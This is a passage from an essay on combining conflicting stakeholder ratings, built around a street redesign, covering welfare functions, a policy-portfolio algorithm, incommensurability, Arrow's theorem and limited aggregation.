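A's score is 8^0.6 × 7^0.3 × 1^0.1 = 6.24 at p = 0 and 1 / (0.6/8 + 0.3/7 + 0.1/1) = 4.59 at p = −1. B scores 6 at every p because all three groups rate it 6. A therefore scores higher than B only when p is above about −0.19.

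A council can therefore count every person equally and still choose B, because the wheelchair users' low score counts for more as p falls. This keeps the size of a group separate from how much priority the worst-off deserve.

The council still has to choose p. The winner depends on whether p is −0.1 or −0.3, but few people could say which they prefer. The rules are also very sensitive to scores near zero. If wheelchair users rate A at 0 instead of 1, its weighted sum falls only from 7.0 to 6.9, but its Nash welfare falls from 6.24 to 0. A group that knows the rule can therefore defeat a design it dislikes by rating it 0.

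Maximin is the most extreme of these rules. It ranks options by their lowest rating, regardless of the groups' weights, so one badly affected person can outweigh a whole town. If every group rates the existing street at 3, and a new design gets 9 from residents, 9 from shopkeepers and 2 from wheelchair users, maximin selects the existing street because its lowest rating is higher.

te Boveldt, Keseru and Macharis (2020), in *Between fairness, welfare and feasibility*, describe the same problem in transport planning. In their example, a fast railway between two cities crosses the territory of a third without stopping there. It has the highest total value, but the third city gets the disturbance and no service. A slower line that stops there spreads the benefits more evenly and has a lower total value. Maximin favours the slower line.

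Bargaining can lead to the same outcome. Public authorities often hold legal powers, such as permits, that let a single authority stop a project. The parties may then settle for whatever requires the least sacrifice from any of them, which political scientists call the *joint decision trap*. On this account, governments that can veto one another may arrive at maximin without pursuing it as an ideal. Te Boveldt and colleagues also note that almost every transport project makes someone worse off, so a strict rule against harming any group would stop nearly all of them.

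One solution is to evaluate a project separately for each party before combining the results. Decision makers can then see which option has the highest total and which is best for the worst-off party, and negotiate between them. This method has been applied to the possible demolition of a motorway linking the Belgian regions of Brussels, Flanders and Wallonia.

### Short lists for every p

A council may not need to agree on p. In the street example, either A or B is best for every value of p up to 1, so the council could compare those two designs directly and ignore the formula. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds short lists like this one when there are too many options to compare by hand.

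They work on *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its result is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. Every stakeholder has a separate measure of reward, and the p-mean combines them with equal weights. A set S of policies is an *α-approximate portfolio* if, for every p up to 1,

max over x in S of Mₚ(x) ≥ α × max over all x of Mₚ(x).

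With α = 0.9, whichever p someone favours, the list contains a policy that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible score for that p.

The algorithm moves upwards through the values of p:

1. It starts at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of stakeholders. For any p below this, the p-mean is so close to the minimum that a single policy is good enough.
2. It finds the best policy for the current p and adds it to the list.
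3. It searches for a higher value of p up to which this policy is sure to stay within the factor α.
4. It moves to that value and repeats the last two steps until it reaches p = 1.

The p-mean of a fixed policy never falls as p rises, so the algorithm does not have to test every p. If a policy's score at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best score at the upper end, the policy also scores at least α times the best score at every p in between.

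Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This limit does not depend on the number of stakeholders. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9, their proof allows more than 40 policies, but none of the lists in their experiments had more than 10.

They tested the algorithm on three problems. In the first, a simulated taxi had to divide its time between four routes. In the second, a simulated agency sent aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third came from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health information to mothers in weekly voice messages. Its health workers can phone only some of the women each week, and a policy determines whom they call. The table gives the lowest ratio, over the values of p tested, between the best policy on the list and the best available.

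| List | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| Two policies | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| Five policies | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Five policies, each the best for a random p | 0.889 | 0.957 |
| Five random policies | 0.627 | 0.635 |

Two well-chosen policies beat five random ones by a wide margin. In the taxi problem, three policies reached 0.97, but eight reached only 0.87, below the 0.9 that the researchers had requested. They attribute the shortfall to randomness in the training. The guarantee depends on finding the best policy for each p, which reinforcement learning cannot ensure.

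The algorithm also needs many optimizations (69 for a list of seven policies in the health problem). Kim and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut that starts with a very low p and p = 1, then repeatedly adds a value in the gap where the list seems weakest. For a list of the same length, it needed seven optimizations and reached 0.990. In the disaster problem, it reached 0.921 with two policies, and adding three more did not improve the result.

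Kim and colleagues argue that such a list is easier to use than a Pareto front, because each policy on it is the best for some view of how much priority the worst-off should get. For the health programme, they show three policies' results for each age group and level of education, so staff can see whom each policy would favour. The experiments compared policies that the researchers had already trained, and they show that a few policies can cover the whole range of p. No staff chose from the list, so the experiments didn't test whether people choose better with a short list.

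For the street with population weights, A and B together meet the definition for any α. But B alone reaches more than 85 per cent of the best score for every p, so at α = 0.85 the list can contain only B, and the council never sees A. A high ratio can also hide a large difference between options. At p = 0, B's score is within 4 per cent of A's, although wheelchair users rate one at 6 and the other at 1.

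The list also depends on the weights. If the three groups count equally, as in Kim and colleagues' formula, B is best for every p up to 1, and A drops off the list. C appears on neither list, although it is best for 30 per cent of all possible weights and is the shopkeepers' favourite. The council could ask for a list that covers every set of weights as well as every p, but on this street that list would be the full Pareto front of A, B and C.

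## Whether conflicting evaluations can be put on one scale

Choosing among A, B and C means comparing what residents gain with what wheelchair users lose. A weighted sum treats a point on one group's scale as worth a fixed number of points on another's. Many critics of combined scores deny that such an exchange rate exists for every pair of values. But part of the disagreement over a street is about facts, and better information could settle that part.

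### Disagreements of fact, interest and value

If residents expect cyclists to slow down on a street without kerbs and wheelchair users expect them to speed up, they disagree about a fact, and a month's trial with speed cameras would do much to settle it. A conflict of interest can remain when everyone agrees on the facts, as when a baker wants three metres of pavement for tables and a wheelchair user needs the same three metres to get past. People can also disagree about values without having a personal stake. For example, two councillors who live elsewhere may disagree about whether unaided access for a few people matters more than convenience for many.

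Real disputes usually mix questions of fact with questions of value. In *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (1998), Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill retell an example that the philosopher Otto Neurath gave in 1919. Two factories make the same quantity of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. A market would favour whichever was cheaper. Neurath asked how a planned economy would choose between them, and answered that it depended on how much coal later generations would need. That depends partly on facts, such as whether water or solar power might replace coal. The choice also depends on how much extra work people today should do so that others do not freeze later, which is a value judgment that forecasts of solar power cannot settle.

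The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that without market prices, economic calculation would be impossible, and therefore so would a rational economy. He assumed that a rational choice needs a common unit. Martinez-Alier and colleagues reject that assumption, basing their case on a distinction between two words that people often use interchangeably.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two things are *incommensurable* if no unit measures the value of both, and *incomparable* if they do not stand in any relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good". These are the definitions of the philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to any two options that are not equally good and of which neither is better.)

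Incomparable things are always incommensurable, because a shared unit would make a comparison possible. But incommensurable things can still be comparable. Chang imagines someone who can spend her annual bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. No unit measures the value of both, but the gift can still be morally better. The Mohs scale similarly ranks minerals by which ones scratch others, but does not show how much harder one is than another.

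Chang argues that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Design A can be better than B for the average user's satisfaction while B is better than A for the number of people who can use the street unaided. People who accept both judgments may still disagree about which should decide the matter. According to Munda, the conflict is over which term to use to rank the options.

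An analyst can always find some unit that the options share. Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, gives the example of a juice maker, who can compare apples and oranges by their sugar content. This comparison is useful for making juice but ignores everything else about the fruit. Similarly, a city can price every effect of a street design, but the total measures only what the prices capture.

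Evaluations that lack a common unit cannot be combined in a weighted sum, but a reasoned choice between the options is still possible. A critic who denies this has to show that the options are incomparable, which is a stronger claim than that they lack a common unit.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz concludes that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

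The argument also applies to the street. Suppose a councillor cannot say which of A and B is better. Adding a bench improves A. If she still cannot rank A with the bench against B, then she did not judge A and B equally good, because if she had, the bench would have made A better than B.

One reply is that she doesn't know enough about the designs. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one design is better. The philosopher John Broome defends this view with his collapsing principle: if "x is better than y" is more true than "y is better than x", then x is better than y. Chang answers that the principle is plausible only for values that have a cardinal unit, like weights on a pair of scales, and it is hard to believe that all values do. The vagueness view still has a practical attraction. If "better" is vague, each set of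 weights is one way of making it precise, and acceptability analysis can be understood as an analysis of these different ways.

Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she proposes that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with every earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument is a version of the paradox of the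 heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter until there is no heap left.

The dispute over parity matters to a council mainly because the two sides disagree about what can justify a choice. Chang holds that a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options holds, and being on a par is enough. Amartya Sen asks for less in his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*. He distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. Careful reasoning can produce a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The reasoning may then end with a maximal option that is not optimal. If dominance is the only ranking everyone accepts for the street, A, B and C are all maximal and none is optimal. The council can reasonably build any of these three, but not D.

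Sen's standard is acceptable for a single decision. Across many streets it is too permissive, because a council could choose the maximal design that wheelchair users like least every time without ever making an unreasonable choice by that standard.

### People trade such values anyway

Cities decide how many lifts to install in their stations, so they do weigh access against money. Economists have often defended *completeness*, the axiom that a rational person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, by arguing that "people, in the end, make choices". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes this defence and notes that completeness has troubled decision theorists from the start. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from the lack of a ranking.

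A choice alone doesn't show whether a person ranks the options, since someone with no ranking can still toss a coin. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* tests for indifference by slightly improving one option. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if it gains a dollar. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, she has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

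Raz adds that refusing to trade can be part of valuing something. Most people would resent an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, someone who accepts lacks the attitude that companionship requires, though she isn't irrational. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The objection is less damaging in a public decision, because a council has to consider the conventions of the people affected. For example, wheelchair users may accept compensation for months of building noise but regard payment for losing access as an insult.

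### The money pump

The best-known argument for completeness is that people with preferential gaps can end up paying for something they could have had free. Suppose a council has a contract for A, cannot rank A against B, and still could not rank them if either cost €1,000 more. A contractor offers to swap A for B, and the council has no reason to refuse. He then offers to swap B back for A for €1,000, and again the council has no reason to refuse. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the contract it started with and €1,000 less.

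Nothing forces the council to make the second swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a sequence that is harder to escape. In terms of the street, the council knows in advance that it will face these offers:

| Step | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays €1,000 and keeps A | Goes to step 2 |
| 2 | Pays €2,000 and keeps A | Goes to step 3 |
| 3 | Gets B free | Goes to step 4 |
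| 4 | Pays €1,000 and gets B | Keeps A free |

The council reasons backwards from step 4, where it could choose either option because it cannot rank A against B, even when B costs €1,000. Refusing at step 3 therefore risks paying for B, with no chance of anything it prefers to a free B, so it would accept. Step 2 is then a choice between A for €2,000 and B for free, which it also cannot rank. Refusing at step 1 therefore risks paying €2,000 for A, with no chance of anything it prefers to A for €1,000. So it pays the €1,000, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

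*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. A council that refused B free at step 3 would not pay for it at step 4, and one that refused A for €1,000 would not pay €2,000 for it. The essay shows that someone who follows this policy never has to act against her preferences, provided they are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Gustafsson's argument excludes the policy by assuming that only the options still open should guide a choice, which would make the council's earlier refusals irrelevant.

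That seems too strict for a public body, which keeps minutes and has to explain why it paid for something it had turned down when it was free. It may be right for a person who has no such record to answer to. Either way, the conclusion is only that the council should be able to rank A and B when it compares them. Supporters of a combined score need more than that, because the conclusion doesn't establish which ranking is correct, and a complete ranking can exist without a unit of measurement, as on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness.

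Incomplete preferences raise another problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences conflict with two plausible principles taken together. One is Independence, the axiom about mixing a third lottery into two others, which Harsanyi's theorem relies on. The other is Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is preferable to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferable to some possible outcome of the second. The paper keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

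### One group's 6 and another group's 6

So far, one person has made the comparison. But the columns of the street table come from different people, and a 6 from residents may not mean the same as a 6 from wheelchair users.

A weighted sum requires a point to be worth the same amount for everyone, but it does not require the two 6s to be equal. If shopkeepers are habitually generous, subtracting 4 from each of their scores lowers every design's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. A difference in the size of a point can change the ranking. With equal weights, A, B and C total 16, 18 and 17. If one of the shopkeepers' points is worth one and a half of anyone else's, the totals become 19.5, 21 and 21.5, and C overtakes B.

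Maximin does require the groups' score levels to be comparable, because it picks the option whose lowest score from any group is highest. If we subtract 4 from every score in the shopkeepers' column, the lowest scores are 1 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. Maximin then selects C instead of B, although B still has the highest weighted sum.

The design of a rating scale can have the same effect. In *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (2013), Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer describe a team that compares three designs on yield, safety, controllability and revenues, weighted equally. The team first rates each design from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent) on each criterion, then ranks them, giving 3 points to the best design on each criterion, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst.

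| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 4, 5, 4, 1 | 5, 1, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 4 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Three-point ranks | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 7 |

A wins on the first scale and B on the second, though both scales give the same order on every criterion. In the three-point ranks, A's lead in safety ("excellent" against "inadequate") is only twice its deficit in yield, while in the ratings it is four times the deficit. Jacobs and colleagues note that converting all the columns to a standard range does not settle whether they are comparable, because the same question then arises about the conversion instead of the sum.

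Measuring evaluations in the same physical unit is not enough to make them comparable. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers households that together generate more electricity than the grid can take. Each household is better off exporting two extra kilowatts than one, but a kilowatt may be worth more to one household than to another.

In 1957 Raiffa and the game theorist Duncan Luce wrote that comparing people's utilities would take some "outside thing" that both people could measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out what that could be. It is a change φₜ, such as adding t euros to someone's income, that meets the condition

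u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every person's utility function u, every situation x and every feasible amount t. If an extra euro adds one unit to everyone's utility whatever else happens, the euro is a common unit. The change can be far more abstract than money, but it has to work for everyone at once, and for some sets of preferences nothing does.

Sometimes more than one unit can put conflicting evaluations on the same scale, and the choice of unit can then decide the result. Suppose a resident would pay €40 a month or accept 2 extra minutes of travel a day to have A instead of B, while a wheelchair user would pay €30 or accept 15 extra minutes to have B instead of A. Even if both report their preferences accurately, A wins by 40 to 30 in euros and B wins by 15 to 2 in minutes. Caradonna and Raines say that the unit must be chosen on economic or moral grounds in such cases, and they do not claim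 that a common unit measures how happy people really are.

For people who obey expected utility theory, Harsanyi's sum and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores, are the same procedure carried out in different units. So is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them. The result can therefore depend on the choice of units. If the street ratings were utilities and the groups counted equally, B would come out best under all three methods, so the council would not have to choose between them. For other streets, the methods could give different results.

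### Arrow's theorem

Stirling and the Texas water study both appeal to the theory of social choice against combined scores. Its central result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of at least three options and produce one collective ranking. Jacobs and colleagues list five conditions:

1. *Collective rationality*: the collective ranking covers all the options and is transitive, so that if A is above B and B above C, A is above C.
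2. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any complete and transitive rankings that people may have.
3. *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options does not depend on which other options are available.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's ranking always determines the collective one.

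No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of designs violates the first, because most groups prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving 3 points to each group's favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the third violates the fourth. B wins with 6 points, against 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for D, but if the city drops D and scores the rest 2, 1 and 0, A, B and C tie at 3 points each.

The street example also shows why a cleverer rule would not solve the problem. Residents rank the three designs A, B, C; shopkeepers rank them C, A, B; and wheelchair users rank them B, C, A. Suppose that residents and shopkeepers always get their way when they agree. Then A is above B. If A is also above C, residents have got their way on A and C against both other groups. If not, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so shopkeepers have got their way on B and C against both other groups. By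 the fourth condition, the group that prevailed gets its way on that pair whenever all the groups rank those two designs as they do here, however they rank the rest. A further step extends this power to every pair. The full proof starts with the set of all groups, which gets its way when its members agree, and uses the same reasoning to shrink the set until one group is left.

### How far the theorem reaches

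Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only each group's ranking of the designs. These rules ignore the size of the differences, such as wheelchair users putting A five points below B while residents put it two points above. A weighted sum of comparable scores uses those differences, so the theorem does not apply to it. With fixed weights, the sum meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for scores: it ranks every design, places A above B when every group scores A higher, compares A with B without using D's scores, and lets no group dictate the result as long as at least two groups have enough weight to affect it.

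Having numbers is not sufficient, however. Jacobs and colleagues bring together proofs by several economists to show what makes the difference.

| What the scores in a column convey | Columns not comparable | Columns comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Impossible | Possible, e.g. maximin |
| Sizes of differences | Impossible | Possible, e.g. a weighted sum |
| Ratios, with a true zero | Impossible, unless no score is negative | Possible |

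If nobody can say how a point on the shopkeepers' scale compares with a point on the residents', multiplying all the shopkeepers' scores by 1.5 must not change a rule's result. It can change the result of a weighted sum, as C's victory over B showed. The exception in the bottom row explains some of the appeal of Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores together. Doubling all the shopkeepers' scores doubles every design's product and leaves the order unchanged, but this method requires scores with a meaningful zero.

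*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits Sen with showing that Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds once some comparisons between people are allowed. Caradonna and Raines prove the stronger result that a planner who has a common unit of utility and accepts Arrow's other axioms must add up the utilities, even though critics cite Arrow's theorem as a reason not to.

Some combined scores do violate Arrow's independence condition. Wolfert's standardised scores get their common unit from the list of options, and removing option D in the street example changes the winner from B to C. A city can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale beforehand, for instance by agreeing that 0 means being unable to use the street at all, but someone still has to judge that being unable to use it is as bad for one group as for another.

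Engineers have argued about how Arrow's theorem applies to design since 1996, when George Hazelrigg used it to attack popular design methods and claimed that there is no such thing as the overall satisfaction of a group of customers. Scott and Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. They argued that engineers combine criteria rather than voters' preferences, and that conditions that are fair to voters may be unreasonable for criteria. The philosopher Maarten Franssen answered in 2005 that the two problems have the same structure, with each criterion's ranking of the designs in place of a voter's, and that the conditions are reasonable when properly interpreted. Independence, for example, would mean that the order of two bridge designs should not depend on a third. Keeney later said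 that Hazelrigg and Franssen had misinterpreted the theorem.

Jacobs and colleagues think the two sides made different assumptions about what engineers know. Keeney builds group utility from individual utilities that he takes to be comparable, while Hazelrigg and Franssen keep Arrow's assumption that they are not. That seems right, and it makes the dispute a question about each case rather than about a theorem. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that comparable criteria are very rare in engineering. One reason they give is that no gain in production speed can make up for a product too weak to hold together, but an engineer can discard the designs that are too weak and trade speed against strength among the rest. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that some people treat values such as safety as *protected*, meaning they refuse to trade them at all.

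Franssen's argument is also a problem for side-by-side presentation. He applied it to Stuart Pugh's method, in which engineers mark each design as better or worse than a reference design on each criterion and are told not to add up the marks. Franssen pointed out that the engineers still aim at an overall judgement. A councillor who reads three separate columns and ranks the designs in her head is doing the same. If she uses only the order in each column, Arrow's theorem applies to her as much as to a formula. If she considers how badly A treats wheelchair users, she is comparing intensities between groups, which critics said nobody could do.

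The Pareto front avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up the first condition. It ranks one design above another only when no group objects, and leaves A, B and C unranked. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) confirms that the theorem does not cover such incomplete rankings. It also calls the unanimity rule *oligarchic* and not very attractive, since any group, however small, can block any comparison. The problem returns once somebody needs a winner. The paper reports a variant of the theorem in which dictatorship follows if the rankings, though incomplete, must have a best or a worst option.

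### Irreducible or merely unmeasured

When a councillor says that she cannot compare A and B, she may have no ranking of them to discover, or she may not have worked it out yet. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists ordinary reasons for indecision, such as unclear options, too little time, and an incomplete list of choices. This kind of indecision should lessen once someone clarifies the options, allows more time, or completes the list. If she has seen the trial results and the costs, has had a month to think, and still cannot rank the designs, more measurement is unlikely to help.

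Decision makers have reason to look more closely at the options before concluding that values conflict. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about what a person has yet to work out, examining an option more closely has some chance of revealing a version that is at least as good on every value and better on one. For example, a version of A with a level crossing might score 8, 7 and 6. It would dominate B, so choosing between those two would no longer require a common scale.

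If the conflict remains, the council can add small improvements to one option and see when a person's preference changes. Suppose it offers to lower kerbs on nearby streets along with design A. Someone who was indifferent will prefer A after the first lowered kerb. If she begins to prefer A somewhere between ten and forty lowered kerbs, she has an imprecise rate of exchange, which an analyst can represent with a range of weights. If no number of lowered kerbs makes her prefer A, the value looks protected, and an analyst would have to invent any weight for it.

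Stated refusals are weak evidence in a dispute, because a group can gain by claiming that nothing would compensate it. Evidence from actual choices would be better but is hard to get. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so two options whose ranges overlap may be impossible to compare. It shows that aggregate data on choices, combined with an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside influence unrelated to people's tastes), can refute the hypothesis that everybody's preferences are complete, and it applies the method to Ohio's 2018 elections. A refutation would show that some people cannot compare some options, but not whether more information would let them do so.

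For comparisons between groups, a council can check whether the same option comes out ahead in every unit that people find acceptable. If B is ahead in euros, in minutes and on a jointly anchored scale, nobody has to decide which unit is right. If A is ahead in euros and B in minutes, as in the example above, further surveys will make both figures more precise but will not resolve the disagreement.

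People who refuse one trade may also accept another. Wheelchair users who reject any payment for losing access to this street might accept that loss in exchange for a step-free route to the hospital. In that case money is the wrong unit, but access in one place can still be traded for access in another.

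## Whether a combined score hides harm to a minority

In the street example, population weights lead the city to build design A although wheelchair users rate it 1. Other groups' higher ratings compensate for that low rating in the weighted sum, but the city has not offered wheelchair users anything in exchange, such as a step-free route to the hospital.

### How A wins

The table compares A with B, the design that every group rates 6.

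| Group | Change in rating from B to A | Weight | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Shopkeepers | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wheelchair users | −5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Wheelchair users lose 5 points and nobody gains more than 2, yet A leads by a full point because nine out of ten users gain something. Suppose wheelchair users have weight w, and residents keep twice the weight of shopkeepers. The other two groups then gain 5/3 of a point on average, and A's lead over B is

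(5/3)(1 − w) − 5w,

which falls to zero at w = 0.25, where B overtakes A.

At their actual weight of 0.1, the ratings wheelchair users give in the city's interviews cannot change which street it builds. If they gave A a 0 and B a 10, A would still beat B by 6.9 to 6.4, and it would beat C and D too. Their ratings can reverse the order of A and B only if their weight is above one seventh.

### Hiding a harm and allowing it

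Critics of combined scores complain that nobody can see the harm in A's total, and also that the rule lets the city inflict it.

The harm is hard to see from the total. A design that all three groups rated 7 would have the same total as A. A design that wheelchair users rate 0 can still total 9.0 if everyone else rates it 10. A reader who knows only the total therefore can't rule out a rating of 0 from a group with a tenth of the weight unless the total is above 9, and the smaller the group, the closer to 10 the total has to be.

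Publishing the columns solves that problem but doesn't change the rule the council uses to choose. A council can read the 1 in the wheelchair users' column and still build A, while a council that used maximin would reject A even if it kept every column secret. Supporters of a combined score can therefore agree to publish the whole table and still defend the choice of A. To answer them, a critic has to explain why small gains for many people should not outweigh a large loss to a few.

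### Whether losses to different people add up

The philosopher John Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the numbers count?* that the number of people who would be harmed should not count when deciding whom to help. In his best-known case, restated in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, someone has a limited supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He reasoned that no individual stands to lose more than one life. He also argued that mild headaches in any number of people do not add up to a migraine, because no one person feels them all.

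Suppose 100 people use the street. If A is chosen over B, the 60 residents and 30 shopkeepers gain a total of 150 points, and the 10 wheelchair users lose a total of 50. On Taurek's view, the 150 points are not a benefit to anyone, because no one person gains more than 2.

Taurek also argued that he might well give David the whole drug if he knew and liked him, which would be wrong if everyone had a duty to prevent the greater loss. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) examines a version in which we can save either one stranger's life or another's arm. Taurek's argument is that the second stranger may save his own arm, that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, and that we therefore have no duty to save the life. Parfit replies that people may give extra weight to their own interests, but a bystander has no such excuse. This reply suits public decisions, because a resident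 may vote for her own convenience but the council has to treat all three groups as strangers. Parfit also thinks that a larger number counts for more precisely because each person gets equal weight.

Lawlor takes a middle position, on which numbers matter and equal chances matter too, and neither always settles the choice.

David and the five all face the same loss, but the losses in the street are unequal. T. M. Scanlon describes a closer case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury would not get worse if he waited. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He compares people's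 objections one at a time, and Jones's objection to an hour of shocks is stronger than any viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football. Numbers matter to Scanlon mainly when the individual losses are equally serious.

If numbers mattered only then, one death would outweigh any number of people becoming permanently bedridden, which many people reject. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle that allows adding in the case of the bedridden and forbids it when the harms to the many are very minor. As Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out, it works as follows:

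1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims.

In the street example, suppose the strength of a claim is the number of points at stake. A resident's claim to A is 0.4 times as strong as a wheelchair user's claim to B, and a shopkeeper's is 0.2 times as strong. If a relevant claim needs at least half the strength of its strongest rival, neither claim counts and the council builds B, even if there are a million residents. If the cut-off is a third, the residents' claims count, their 120 points outweigh the wheelchair users' 50, and the council builds A. Step 3 favours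 the wheelchair users further, since they would be worst off, but someone still has to set the cut-off.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a person's claim counts if one could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most of us can sympathise with someone who would save her own legs before a stranger's life, but much less easily with someone who would keep a stranger off the street to have a nicer view. The residents' 2 points lie somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from a number on a rating scale.

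### Problems for limited aggregation

This principle can produce a circular ranking when options are compared two at a time. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim, and a council can afford one of three projects. A ramp would spare one person a loss of 9 points, a crossing would spare ten people 5 points each, and new paving would spare a hundred people 3 points each. The crossing beats the ramp by 50 to 9, and the paving beats the crossing by 300 to 50. But the ramp beats the paving, because 3 is less than half of 9 and so the claims for paving don't count.

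If all three projects are available and each claim has to be strong enough compared with the 9, the paving drops out and the council builds the crossing. If the ramp then becomes impossible, the council builds the paving instead. The ramp affects which project wins even though it could not win itself, as design D did under Wolfert's standardised scores. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that the cyclic pattern causes two problems for Voorhoeve's theory and that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails.

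Risk raises a further problem for limited aggregation. Imagine that a city of a million people can either prevent one accident that would cost somebody her legs or give everyone a slightly more pleasant street. If nobody knows who the victim would be, each person faces a one-in-a-million risk and may well prefer the pleasant street. If the city knows her name, limited aggregation requires it to prevent the accident. The results are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why knowing her name should matter so much. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, in series of decisions, and that we should give up the principles about such series rather than limited aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal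 Non-Dilemma*, defends limited aggregation against another of Horton's objections.

Defenders of adding up gains and losses can point out that cities already add up small benefits. Every city that lets cars drive faster than walking pace accepts some deaths and injuries so that many people can save a few minutes. Critics often answer that adding ignores the separateness of persons by treating one person's gain and another's loss as if both fell on the same person. *Aggregation and the separateness of persons* (Hirose, 2013) examines several interpretations of this phrase and concludes that none gives a reason to reject aggregation.

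People who accept limited aggregation need to know how much each person stands to lose, whereas those who simply add need only the total. Publishing the columns therefore matters most to people who think adding is the wrong rule.

All these cases are about whom to help. If wheelchair users can use the existing street and A would stop them, the city would be taking away their access, which many people think needs a stronger justification than failing to provide it.

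### Ratings of twenty sites in Montreal

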